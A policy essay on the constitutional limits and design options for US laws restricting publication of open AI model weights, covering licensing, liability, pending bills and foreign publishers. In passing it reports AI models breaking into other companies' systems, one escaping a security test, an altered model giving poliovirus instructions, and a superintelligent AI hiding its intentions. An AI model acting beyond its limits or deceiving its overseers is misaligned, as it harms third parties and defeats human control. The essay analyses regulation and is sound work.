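Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. There is more evidence now, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but stolen credentials are still far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb. If the government had to meet the Pentagon Papers standard for every model, it would lose most of its cases.

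A licensing law might not have to meet the strictest test for prior restraints. A licence lets an official decide each case under published rules, and Mark and Scher classify it as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the procedure is fair. If weights are speech, a release licence is a prior restraint almost by definition, and the *Bernstein* panel thought the encryption licence was one. The requirements are lighter if weights are only a tool or if the rule ignores content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit system for large events in parks without requiring the full set of procedural protections, but it still required adequate standards to guide officials and a way for applicants to challenge a refusal in court.

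### What a fair licensing procedure needs

The full set comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but the Supreme Court still overturned Freedman's conviction because the procedure was unfair. Applied to weights, the *Freedman* line of cases would require roughly this:

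1. The law states clearly which results lead to a refusal.
2. The agency decides by a short, fixed deadline.
3. If the agency wants to refuse, it goes to court and proves its case.
4. The weights stay unpublished only until the court rules, which it must do promptly.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections either way. Mark and Scher similarly advise legislators to assume a high level of protection. This is sensible because a mistake would be harmful and hard to reverse. If Congress assumed that weights weren't speech and a court later struck the law down, every developer that had been refused a license could publish its model that day, before Congress could pass a new law.

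These protections have drawbacks, however. Putting the burden of proof on the government means that a model gets published when it is unclear whether it is dangerous. A fixed deadline also favours publication if tests run late, as AISI's did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The agency might also have to reveal in court exactly how a model helps someone make a weapon. Mark and Scher write that prosecutors often drop leak cases for fear of revealing more secrets at trial. A licensing law would need to provide closed hearings for such evidence and enough staff to test a model before the deadline.

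### An imagined licensing law

Suppose Congress passed a licensing law with the following clauses, and a developer challenged all of them. The likely results, assuming that the First Amendment applies at all, are these:

| What the law says | Under intermediate scrutiny | Under strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may publish a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until an agency has tested an altered version | Survives | Doubtful |
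| The agency must refuse if the altered model greatly helps novices make a virus that could kill thousands | Survives | Survives if the evidence is good |
| The agency must refuse if the altered model can take over defended networks by itself | Probably survives | Depends on what is already public |
| The agency may refuse any release that is "contrary to the public interest" | Fails | Fails |
| The agency must refuse if the model repeats political falsehoods | Not available | Fails |
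| Nobody may publish research on how a refused model was trained | Not available | Almost certainly fails |
| The developer must publish a summary of the test results | Probably survives | Doubtful |

The testing clause is vulnerable under strict scrutiny because it uses the number of operations in a model's training as a rough measure of danger. Congress could improve the clause by adding a quick way to exempt harmless models and by covering small models with dangerous specialized abilities.

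The clause on viruses serves about as strong an interest as a government can have. The developer would argue that a measure less restrictive than refusal would be enough, so the clause would be more likely to survive a challenge if it let the developer remove the dangerous knowledge from the model and apply again. The government would have only thin evidence on what novices can do with a model, and a judge applying strict scrutiny might require better evidence.

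The developer could challenge the hacking clause by arguing that refusing to allow publication of a model no more capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro would protect hardly anybody. Even intermediate scrutiny requires a rule to do some good. The clause would be easier to defend if it applied only to models much more capable than those already public.

The "public interest" clause fails under both standards because it sets no real limits on officials. A hostile official could use it to block a developer for its politics without saying so. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who defend safety laws, agree that some versions of these laws would be invalid, such as one whose regulators rejected every application unread or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet. They see no constitutional problem if no frontier model happens to pass a genuine test.

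Intermediate scrutiny doesn't apply to the clause on political falsehoods, because that clause regulates what the model says. The Supreme Court has also refused to treat false statements as generally unprotected. A clause that dictated a model's values would raise similar problems. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) warns of such problems with regulating the documents in which developers set out those values. The research clause bans papers that people write and read, so the government would have to meet something like the Pentagon Papers standard for each paper.

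The reporting clause raises a different issue because it forces the developer to speak. LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains that courts used to uphold most rules requiring businesses to disclose plain facts, under a lenient standard from the case *Zauderer*. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply that standard to notices California required from pregnancy centres, and it is now less clear which disclosures qualify. A requirement only to summarise test results has a better chance of being upheld than one that makes the developer give its opinion of the risks.

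If parts of a law restricting the publication of weights are unconstitutional, a court can strike them down and keep the rest. Congress would still have to pass the law. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Mark and Scher explain that courts now expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides a major question. They found that no agency had such authority to license models.

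### Due process

Even if weights aren't speech, the government may not deprive an owner of property without due process of law, which normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A developer claiming this protection must first show that it has a property interest. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university didn't renew a teacher's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the teacher had no right to a hearing, because hoping for another year didn't entitle him to it. A developer applying for its first release licence might be in a similar position. Mark and Scher therefore advise Congress to state when an entitlement begins and to let licences expire unless the holder renews them.

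Someone who already holds a licence has a stronger claim. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers involved in accidents unless they put up money to cover the damage, and it did not first consider whether they might be at fault. The Court required a hearing on that question before the suspension.

To decide how much procedure is due, courts weigh the owner's interest, the chance of a mistake and how much it would fall with better procedures, and the government's interest, including the burden of those procedures. For a frontier model, all of these are large. In emergencies, courts have let officials act before holding a hearing, for example to seize rotten food. A brief hold on a release, with a hearing within days, would probably be valid on the same reasoning, because it would only delay publication, which can't be undone.

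An owner singled out by officials can also claim unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, but asked others for only 15 feet. The Court allowed her claim because the difference seemed to have no rational basis. EFF complained that the June order restricted Anthropic's models but not rivals' models with similar hacking abilities. But the government needs only a rational explanation for the difference, so a regulator that keeps good records of its tests should usually win.

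### Compensation for a blocked release

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Mark and Scher note that a developer might claim compensation for the money it spent on a model it can't release, but they don't analyse the claim. Older cases suggest such a claim would usually fail.

In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders had legally acquired Native American artefacts containing eagle feathers before Congress banned their sale. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the traders had lost only the right to sell the artefacts and could still keep, display or give them away. A developer that can't publish its weights is in a better position than those traders, since it can still use the model and sell hosted access to it. Weights are also valuable mostly because the developer alone has them, and a ban on publication doesn't change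 that.

A court would probably apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978) and consider how much money the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government took. A company that began training after Congress had passed a licensing law would find it hard to argue that the law was unexpected. A start-up that had built its whole business on open releases and trained its model before anyone proposed a limit would have a better case. An owner would also have a better case if the government banned it from using its model at all, although the Court has warned owners of commercial goods that new rules may make their goods worthless.

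Customers have an even weaker claim. When the June order cut off Anthropic's models, one customer sued over a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The customer argued mainly that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statutes. Someone who had only hoped to download a model's weights would have no contract to rely on.

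The government is most likely to owe a developer money if it mishandles material the developer submits. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may have to pay if it reveals secrets a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. A licensing agency that took copies of unpublished weights for testing and let them leak could owe the developer a very large sum.

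## Designing a limit on release and enforcing it

A limit on publishing weights can be constitutional and still protect nobody. Its designers have to decide which models it covers, who makes the decision, who has to prove what, and where a developer can appeal. From mildest to strictest, the main options usually work like this:

| Option | Trigger | Who decides | Who must prove what | Appeal | Typical failure |
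|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company threshold | A test result the company chose | The company | Outsiders can't demand proof | None | The company relaxes the threshold when it wants to publish |
| Tests with published results | Any frontier release | The company | The developer shows that it tested, not that the model is safe | To a court, against penalties | A bad result stops nothing |
| Delayed release | The model is finished | The company or a regulator | Whoever wants a longer delay justifies it | To a court, if a regulator sets the delay | Time runs out before defenders have used it |
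| Gated weights | The model is too risky for everyone but safe with some | The company, which vets recipients | Applicants show that they can protect the files | Usually none | One recipient leaks |
| Safe harbour for testing | The developer volunteers for tests | An approved evaluator | The developer shows that it met the standard | To a court, if someone sues | Developers do the required tests and no others |
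| Liability | Somebody suffers harm | A judge or jury | The victim shows carelessness and a link to the harm | To a higher court | The damage exceeds what the developer can pay |
| Release licence | The developer wants to publish a model above a capability threshold | A public agency | Usually the developer shows that the risk is acceptable | To a court | The agency is slow, or refuses whenever it is unsure |
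| Ban | The model falls into a forbidden class | The legislature | The government shows only that the model belongs to the class | A challenge to the law itself | Publishers abroad ignore it |

Legislators can combine these limits. They could, for example, delay the release of every frontier model's weights and require a licence only for models that do well on tests of dangerous biology.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

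OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot have written rules about which models they will release. A company knows its own model best and can apply such a rule without waiting for legislation. But two companies could test the same model and reach opposite decisions. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains that Meta's framework calls for safeguards only when a model has every ability that a threat scenario requires, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act when it has only some of them. If an attack requires five abilities and a model has four, Meta might release the model under its rule when OpenAI or Anthropic would withhold it under theirs.

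A company may also set a rule without publicly applying it. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had published its most advanced series of models without any public assessment against its own framework.

By August 2025, some American companies seemed to be settling on a practice of publishing models behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. Brooks's *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes this practice and notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it trailed closed models. Like Moonshot's rule, the practice sets no upper limit on how dangerous a published model can be.

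Requiring outside tests and publishing the results would at least let other people check a company's reasoning. Brooks opposes most restrictions on open models but would accept requiring developers to get a third-party evaluation before a frontier release, share the findings with a government institute and document the decision to publish. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

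If the law requires only a test, a company that gets a terrible result can still publish the weights. ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, wrote to the Senate with its allies in September, asking that the government rather than the companies set binding safety standards and that independent audits be compulsory.

### Waiting, and choosing who gets the weights

Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed widening access in stages. According to SmarterX, the stages run from a monitored hosted service to a full release of the weights, and the developer moves to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar system of tiers. They would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, and would have AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as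 biosecurity help define the thresholds.

Stages based on evidence are better than a fixed delay, which ends whether or not anyone has used the time. UK AISI published its results on Kimi K3.1 Pro about five weeks after the weights came out, so even a month's delay would have been too short. But someone other than the developer has to be able to decide that the evidence isn't good enough yet, because otherwise a staged release is still a threshold that the company applies to itself.

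A developer can also gate the weights, giving the files only to vetted recipients. This suits research that requires direct access to the weights, but the risk of a leak grows with each recipient. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the files in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. Gating therefore makes sense for a small group with excellent security, while most other vetted users would be better served by a hosted version with fewer filters. If weights return to the US export control list, legislators should make sure that the list doesn't penalise gated release.

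### Rewards for testing and lawsuits afterwards

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal risk if it meets stated conditions. For open weights, the obvious version would protect a developer from certain lawsuits if an approved evaluator had tested an altered copy of its model. This would give developers a reason to test their models without requiring a regulator to approve every release. But they would have much less reason to look for dangers outside the approved tests, so the tests would need frequent updating.

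American labs want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes granting it only to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, with each model released after it passes an independent risk evaluation. At present American releases are occasional and voluntary, so businesses can't plan around them and often start with Qwen or DeepSeek instead.

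This arrangement would increase the number of open models while giving an evaluator a say over each one, which neither side of the July dispute had offered. Its weakness is that labs would get help against distillation in return for releasing weights that anyone could distil, and they keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. A lab that valued secrecy more than cooperation would decline, and the arrangement would then not limit what it published. The schedule would also pressure evaluators to pass a model that was due for release.

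Liability applies only after harm has occurred. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, a bill that three members of the US House of Representatives are drafting, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models attacked a company that OpenAI did not want to harm. It fits misuse of published weights less well. If a criminal trains an open model to attack a hospital, a court might not count the attack as unintended, because the criminal intended it. The hospital might also be unable to find out which model the criminal used.

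The threat of a lawsuit also gives a developer too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. A company worth $20 billion could pay for at most 0.4% of a $5 trillion disaster. Liability is more useful for frequent, moderate harm such as theft from businesses.

Brooks objects that uncertain liability hurts open developers most, because they can't control how others use or alter their models. Laws that exempt cheap models also create what he calls a regulatory cliff near the frontier, where a slightly larger model exposes its developer to claims of unknown size. A clear list of required tests would reduce that uncertainty, which is a good reason to pair liability with a safe harbour.

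### Who should have to prove what

Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. The case for a restriction would have to meet a minimum level of confidence, so that it rests on a well-supported estimate of catastrophe rather than a guess. He points out that others can also help prevent a disaster, including banks that block payments and companies that check orders for synthetic DNA.

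Özcan and colleagues put the burden on the other side, warning that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse is not evidence of safety and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The disagreement matters most when testers can't tell whether a model is dangerous, and a small calculation shows how much can depend on it.

Suppose that blocking a release would cost businesses $30 million. If the model is the dangerous kind, publishing it would cause $300 million of expected harm, and otherwise it would cause none. The two errors balance when

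chance that the model is dangerous × $300 million = $30 million

which gives a chance of 10%. Above that, publication does more harm than good on average.

Neither of the simplest legal standards sets a threshold near this 10% figure. If the government must show that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, a developer can publish a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous, although the expected harm is $120 million and the benefit is $30 million. If the developer must show that its model is 99% likely to be safe, the agency blocks a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, although the expected harm of $15 million is only half the benefit. When the possible harm is a pandemic, the balancing point falls far below 10%, and it becomes much harder to defend requiring the government to have confident evidence of danger before it blocks a release.

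Brooks also wrote that even the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in August 2025, but UK AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed that it no longer holds for hacking. His rule doesn't depend on that judgement. Applied to the evidence of December 2026, it might allow a limit on the models that are best at hacking while still ruling out limits on most others.

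Legislators can split the burden between the developer and the agency. The developer has the model, so it should have to test an altered version and hand over the results before it can publish the weights. Once it has handed them over, the agency should have to explain any refusal and defend it in court, as the First Amendment might require anyway. Brooks already accepts the developer's half of this. Senate negotiators have discussed something similar, a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Rozen (2026) adds in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the federal courts would have a role.

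An appeal also needs a judge who can follow the evidence. One reader, in a discussion (*RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*) of an earlier licensing proposal, preferred that technical experts decide whether to approve a model and that judges ensure a fair process. This seems right for test scores, but it works less well for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because machine learning experts have no special authority on that question.

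### Waiting for a first small disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander takes the risks of AI seriously but argues against pushing for a ban now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that open weights probably won't last, but he would rather let events show this than fight a powerful industry coalition over it. He thinks the public hates paying to prepare for a threat and overreacts once it arrives, so campaigners should use their influence only on dangers where the first warning would come too late.

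Alexander puts a takeover by a superintelligent AI in that group, since such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He leaves out hacking because he expects that criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, and that governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He also values open weights because they let people own their AI instead of renting it on a company's terms.

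Events in 2026 give his political theory some support. When ARI and its allies wrote to the Senate in September, they cited that summer's incidents with AI agents, and several strong bills followed within three months. But these incidents mostly involved closed models, which their owners could change or withdraw. If the first disaster involves an open-weight model, a ban will leave that model in circulation, along with all other weights published before the ban.

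Alexander admits that biology is the harder case. He is reassured by the record of bioterrorism, because the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He argues that AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to alarm governments before a much larger one becomes possible. He thinks the best objection is that attacks are so rare that none might happen between those two points.

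The size of that problem depends on how often people attempt attacks. Suppose attempts come at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt during that year, and so no warning, is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Alexander replies that AI would probably also make attempts more frequent. If it raised the rate to two a year, the chance of no warning would fall to e^(−2), or about 14%. These rates are invented, but even a 14% chance of no warning is high when the next attack could kill thousands.

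His argument is therefore fairly persuasive for hacking and weak for biology. It also concerns where campaigners should spend their effort, so a legislator who already has the votes has less reason to follow it. Congress could pass a narrow limit on biology now and create an emergency power that officials would use for hacking only if the threat got worse.

### Would the SAFE AI Act require permission to publish?

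Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is a Republican and the other two are Democrats. It is one of three serious federal bills on frontier AI. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic has also shown lawmakers a draft of its own. The four differ in who tests a model and how a release can be stopped:

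| Proposal | Who tests | How the government can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Nobody may release an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
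| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce, whom the labs may pay | Commerce asks a judge to block the model |

According to an account that comes mainly from Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require federal permission to release a model, while the SAFE AI Act would let a developer release a model that met the government's standards unless the secretary objected. If officials did nothing, the developer could release such a model under the SAFE AI Act but not under the MONITOR Act.

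The difference may be smaller in practice. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test each model before its developer deployed it, even internally, and the model would have to meet federal standards. A developer whose model was close to the limit would want to know the secretary's view before posting weights it could never take back. The Act could therefore work like a licensing requirement for the most dangerous models, though not for every release.

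The sponsors have said little publicly about open weights. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but doesn't mention publishing weights. A final law should state that posting weights for download counts as releasing a model, because otherwise a developer could argue that it had deployed nothing.

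Timing is a bigger weakness. The secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed ones about a year before the standards apply.

Anthropic's draft bill would set a much higher bar for the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce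 Department. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) welcomes a court-enforceable test but expects the law's effect to depend on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent".

A requirement that harm be "imminent" suits hosted models, which their owners can switch off when a danger is close. Published weights may become dangerous only a year later, when somebody retrains them. For a release that can't be undone, the legal test should be whether harm is likely at any time before defenders are ready for it.

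Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. That is plausible, since in June the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two models offline by sending a letter, without involving a judge. But the June order rested on weak legal grounds, and a power that is more clearly defined, though harder to use, might survive more legal challenges. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the draft.

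The bills also differ on who should run the tests. An evaluator paid by the lab may want to be hired again, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes another House draft, in which licensed private auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks and whether their measures are adequate. Government evaluators avoid this conflict of interest, but they answer to politicians, and an administration that wanted to help or punish a company could pressure them. Having the regulator assign auditors at random and collect their fees from the labs would address much of both problems.

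### One model under three rules

Suppose an American company wants to publish a model with these results:

- After hostile fine-tuning, it takes over a defended simulated network in six of ten attempts. The best model that people can already download manages three.
- It scores 35% on a test of laboratory problem-solving in biology, where experts average 40%.
- Closed models with the same hacking ability have been on sale for four months, and an equal open-weight model will probably arrive in another five.

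Under a company threshold like Moonshot's, the developer compares its model with closed models that have been public for at least three months. If its model doesn't exceed them, the developer publishes it immediately.

Under a law like Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the release posed an imminent risk of mass injury or of a billion dollars of damage from a cyberattack. Six successes in ten attempts would be evidence of the model's ability, but not that anyone was about to attack a hospital with it. Unless officials had evidence of a particular plot, the judge would probably refuse to block the release, and the company would publish after a short delay.

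The third rule is a release licence, which requires the developer to show that an altered copy of the model can't take over defended networks by itself. The agency refuses to grant the licence. The developer can remove hacking skill from the model and apply again, or sell hosted access in the meantime.

Small changes in the facts affect the rules differently:

| Change | Company threshold | Court order for imminent danger | Release licence |
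|---|---|---|---|
| None | Publish now | Probably publish | Refuse |
| Equal closed models came out only two months ago | Wait a month | Probably publish | Refuse |
| Somebody else publishes an equal model tomorrow | Publish now | Publish | Refuse, unless the law counts marginal risk |
| The biology score is 60% instead of 35% | Publish now, if the rule covers only hacking | Uncertain | Refuse, perhaps even after the hacking skill is gone |

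The company threshold does not cover the biology result, and the licence can keep blocking a model's release after the block no longer protects anyone. A good licensing law would cover both subjects and require the agency to review its decision when an equally capable model becomes available elsewhere.

Whether the licence is worth having for this model depends partly on the lag before an equal model arrives. Suppose that, until then, publication would cause $4 million of expected harm and bring $3 million of benefits each month. Blocking the release would save a net $5 million if the lag were five months, but only $1 million if it were one month, and the testing and the hearing could easily cost that much. A regulator that expects such a short lag should probably allow the release of hacking models unless the possible harm is very large, and concentrate on biology.

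Mike Masnick would object to the licence on other grounds. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), he accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. The complaint is somewhat persuasive for hacking, because removing that skill might also make a model worse at ordinary programming. It is much less persuasive for virology, which most customers of a general model never use.

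### What officials can do before and after publication

Before publication, a regulator deals with perhaps ten companies that have offices, bank accounts and staff who might report a violation, but afterwards it would have to deal with everyone who downloaded the file. Penalties therefore have to deter the developer from publishing in the first place. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists as proposed but not enacted, would require developers to go through an Energy Department testing programme. ObjectSecurity puts the penalty for deploying a model without complying at $1 million or more a day. A daily fine normally pushes an offender to stop, but a developer that has published weights can't stop other people from using them. A large fixed penalty, or one based on revenue, would suit this offence better.

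Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in Tech Policy Press in August that the government should review open models the same way as closed ones and bar those that fail. He gives the example of Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in dropping the requirement for rigorous tests just because the next version is open.

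A review of an open model can test a version with its safeguards stripped out, since anyone can strip them out after release. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked. A common objection is that such alterations make review pointless. MacCarthy replies that closed models' safeguards fail too, but testing an altered version is a better answer because it takes the alterations into account.

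The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, doubts that a ban on open weights could work. Copies spread around the world in minutes, Peng says, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the files. MacCarthy replies that people have to get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He compares a ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some criminals ignore them.

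Both are partly right, because misusers differ. A teenager who wants to break into a school's network will probably give up if the model isn't on Hugging Face and no cloud company offers it. An organised gang can get the file from a foreign site or a file-sharing network and run it on its own machines. If gangs and spy agencies make up 5% of misusers but would do 80% of the harm, a measure that stops everyone else prevents only 20% of the harm.

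Hosts can take down the official files of a banned model and stop selling access to it, which removes the easiest ways to get or use it. They can also compare uploads with a digital fingerprint of the banned file, but compressing the weights or training them a little further changes the fingerprint. Cloud companies could look for customers who run very large models, but they would have to inspect private workloads to know which model each customer was running.

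Peng's point about lawful users holds whatever the hosts do. Businesses would obey the ban at once and lose the model, while the most capable criminals would lose little. Blocking a model that is already public is therefore a worse trade-off than refusing its release, which also keeps the weights from those criminals until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Officials should reserve takedowns for models so dangerous that stopping amateurs alone would justify the loss to lawful users. That could be true of a model that helps novices make a virus, because amateurs are a large part of that danger.

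### Publishers abroad

An American licensing rule can't stop a company in Beijing or Paris from posting weights. If a foreign developer releases an equal model a month after Washington blocks an American one, the rule will have delayed the release of such a model by a month, and the American developer will have lost customers to a competitor. Tighter controls on chip sales, which Amodei favours, would slow the training of foreign models but wouldn't stop foreign companies from releasing the models they do train.

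MacCarthy accepts that companies and facilities beyond American jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem. He would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the US market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. That would give Chinese companies a reason to submit to tests, because they want American businesses to build on their models and pay for their hosted services. The threat of exclusion would matter less to a developer that publishes mainly to win users at home or in poorer countries. Carrying it out would also deprive American businesses of the cheap models many now use.

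For the rest, MacCarthy relies on agreement with China. In August he suggested that the US and Chinese governments use their AI safety talks, due to begin in September, to start cooperating on dangerous models. He thinks cooperation on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control is feasible if it stays narrow and technical, and points out that the two countries' police already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He argues that excluding open models from American reviews gives away something Washington could have offered in return.

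A narrow agreement might commit each government to test its own companies' frontier models in biology and hacking, and to block the release of any that fail. It would need few members at first, because only a handful of countries have companies that can train such a model. The Chinese government can already block a release.

Both governments could also detect a breach easily, because anybody can download and test a published model. Inspectors would struggle to discover a model that a state had trained in secret, so the agreement would do nothing about secret military models. But it could remove each government's best excuse for allowing a dangerous release, which is that a company in the other country is about to publish an equivalent model anyway.
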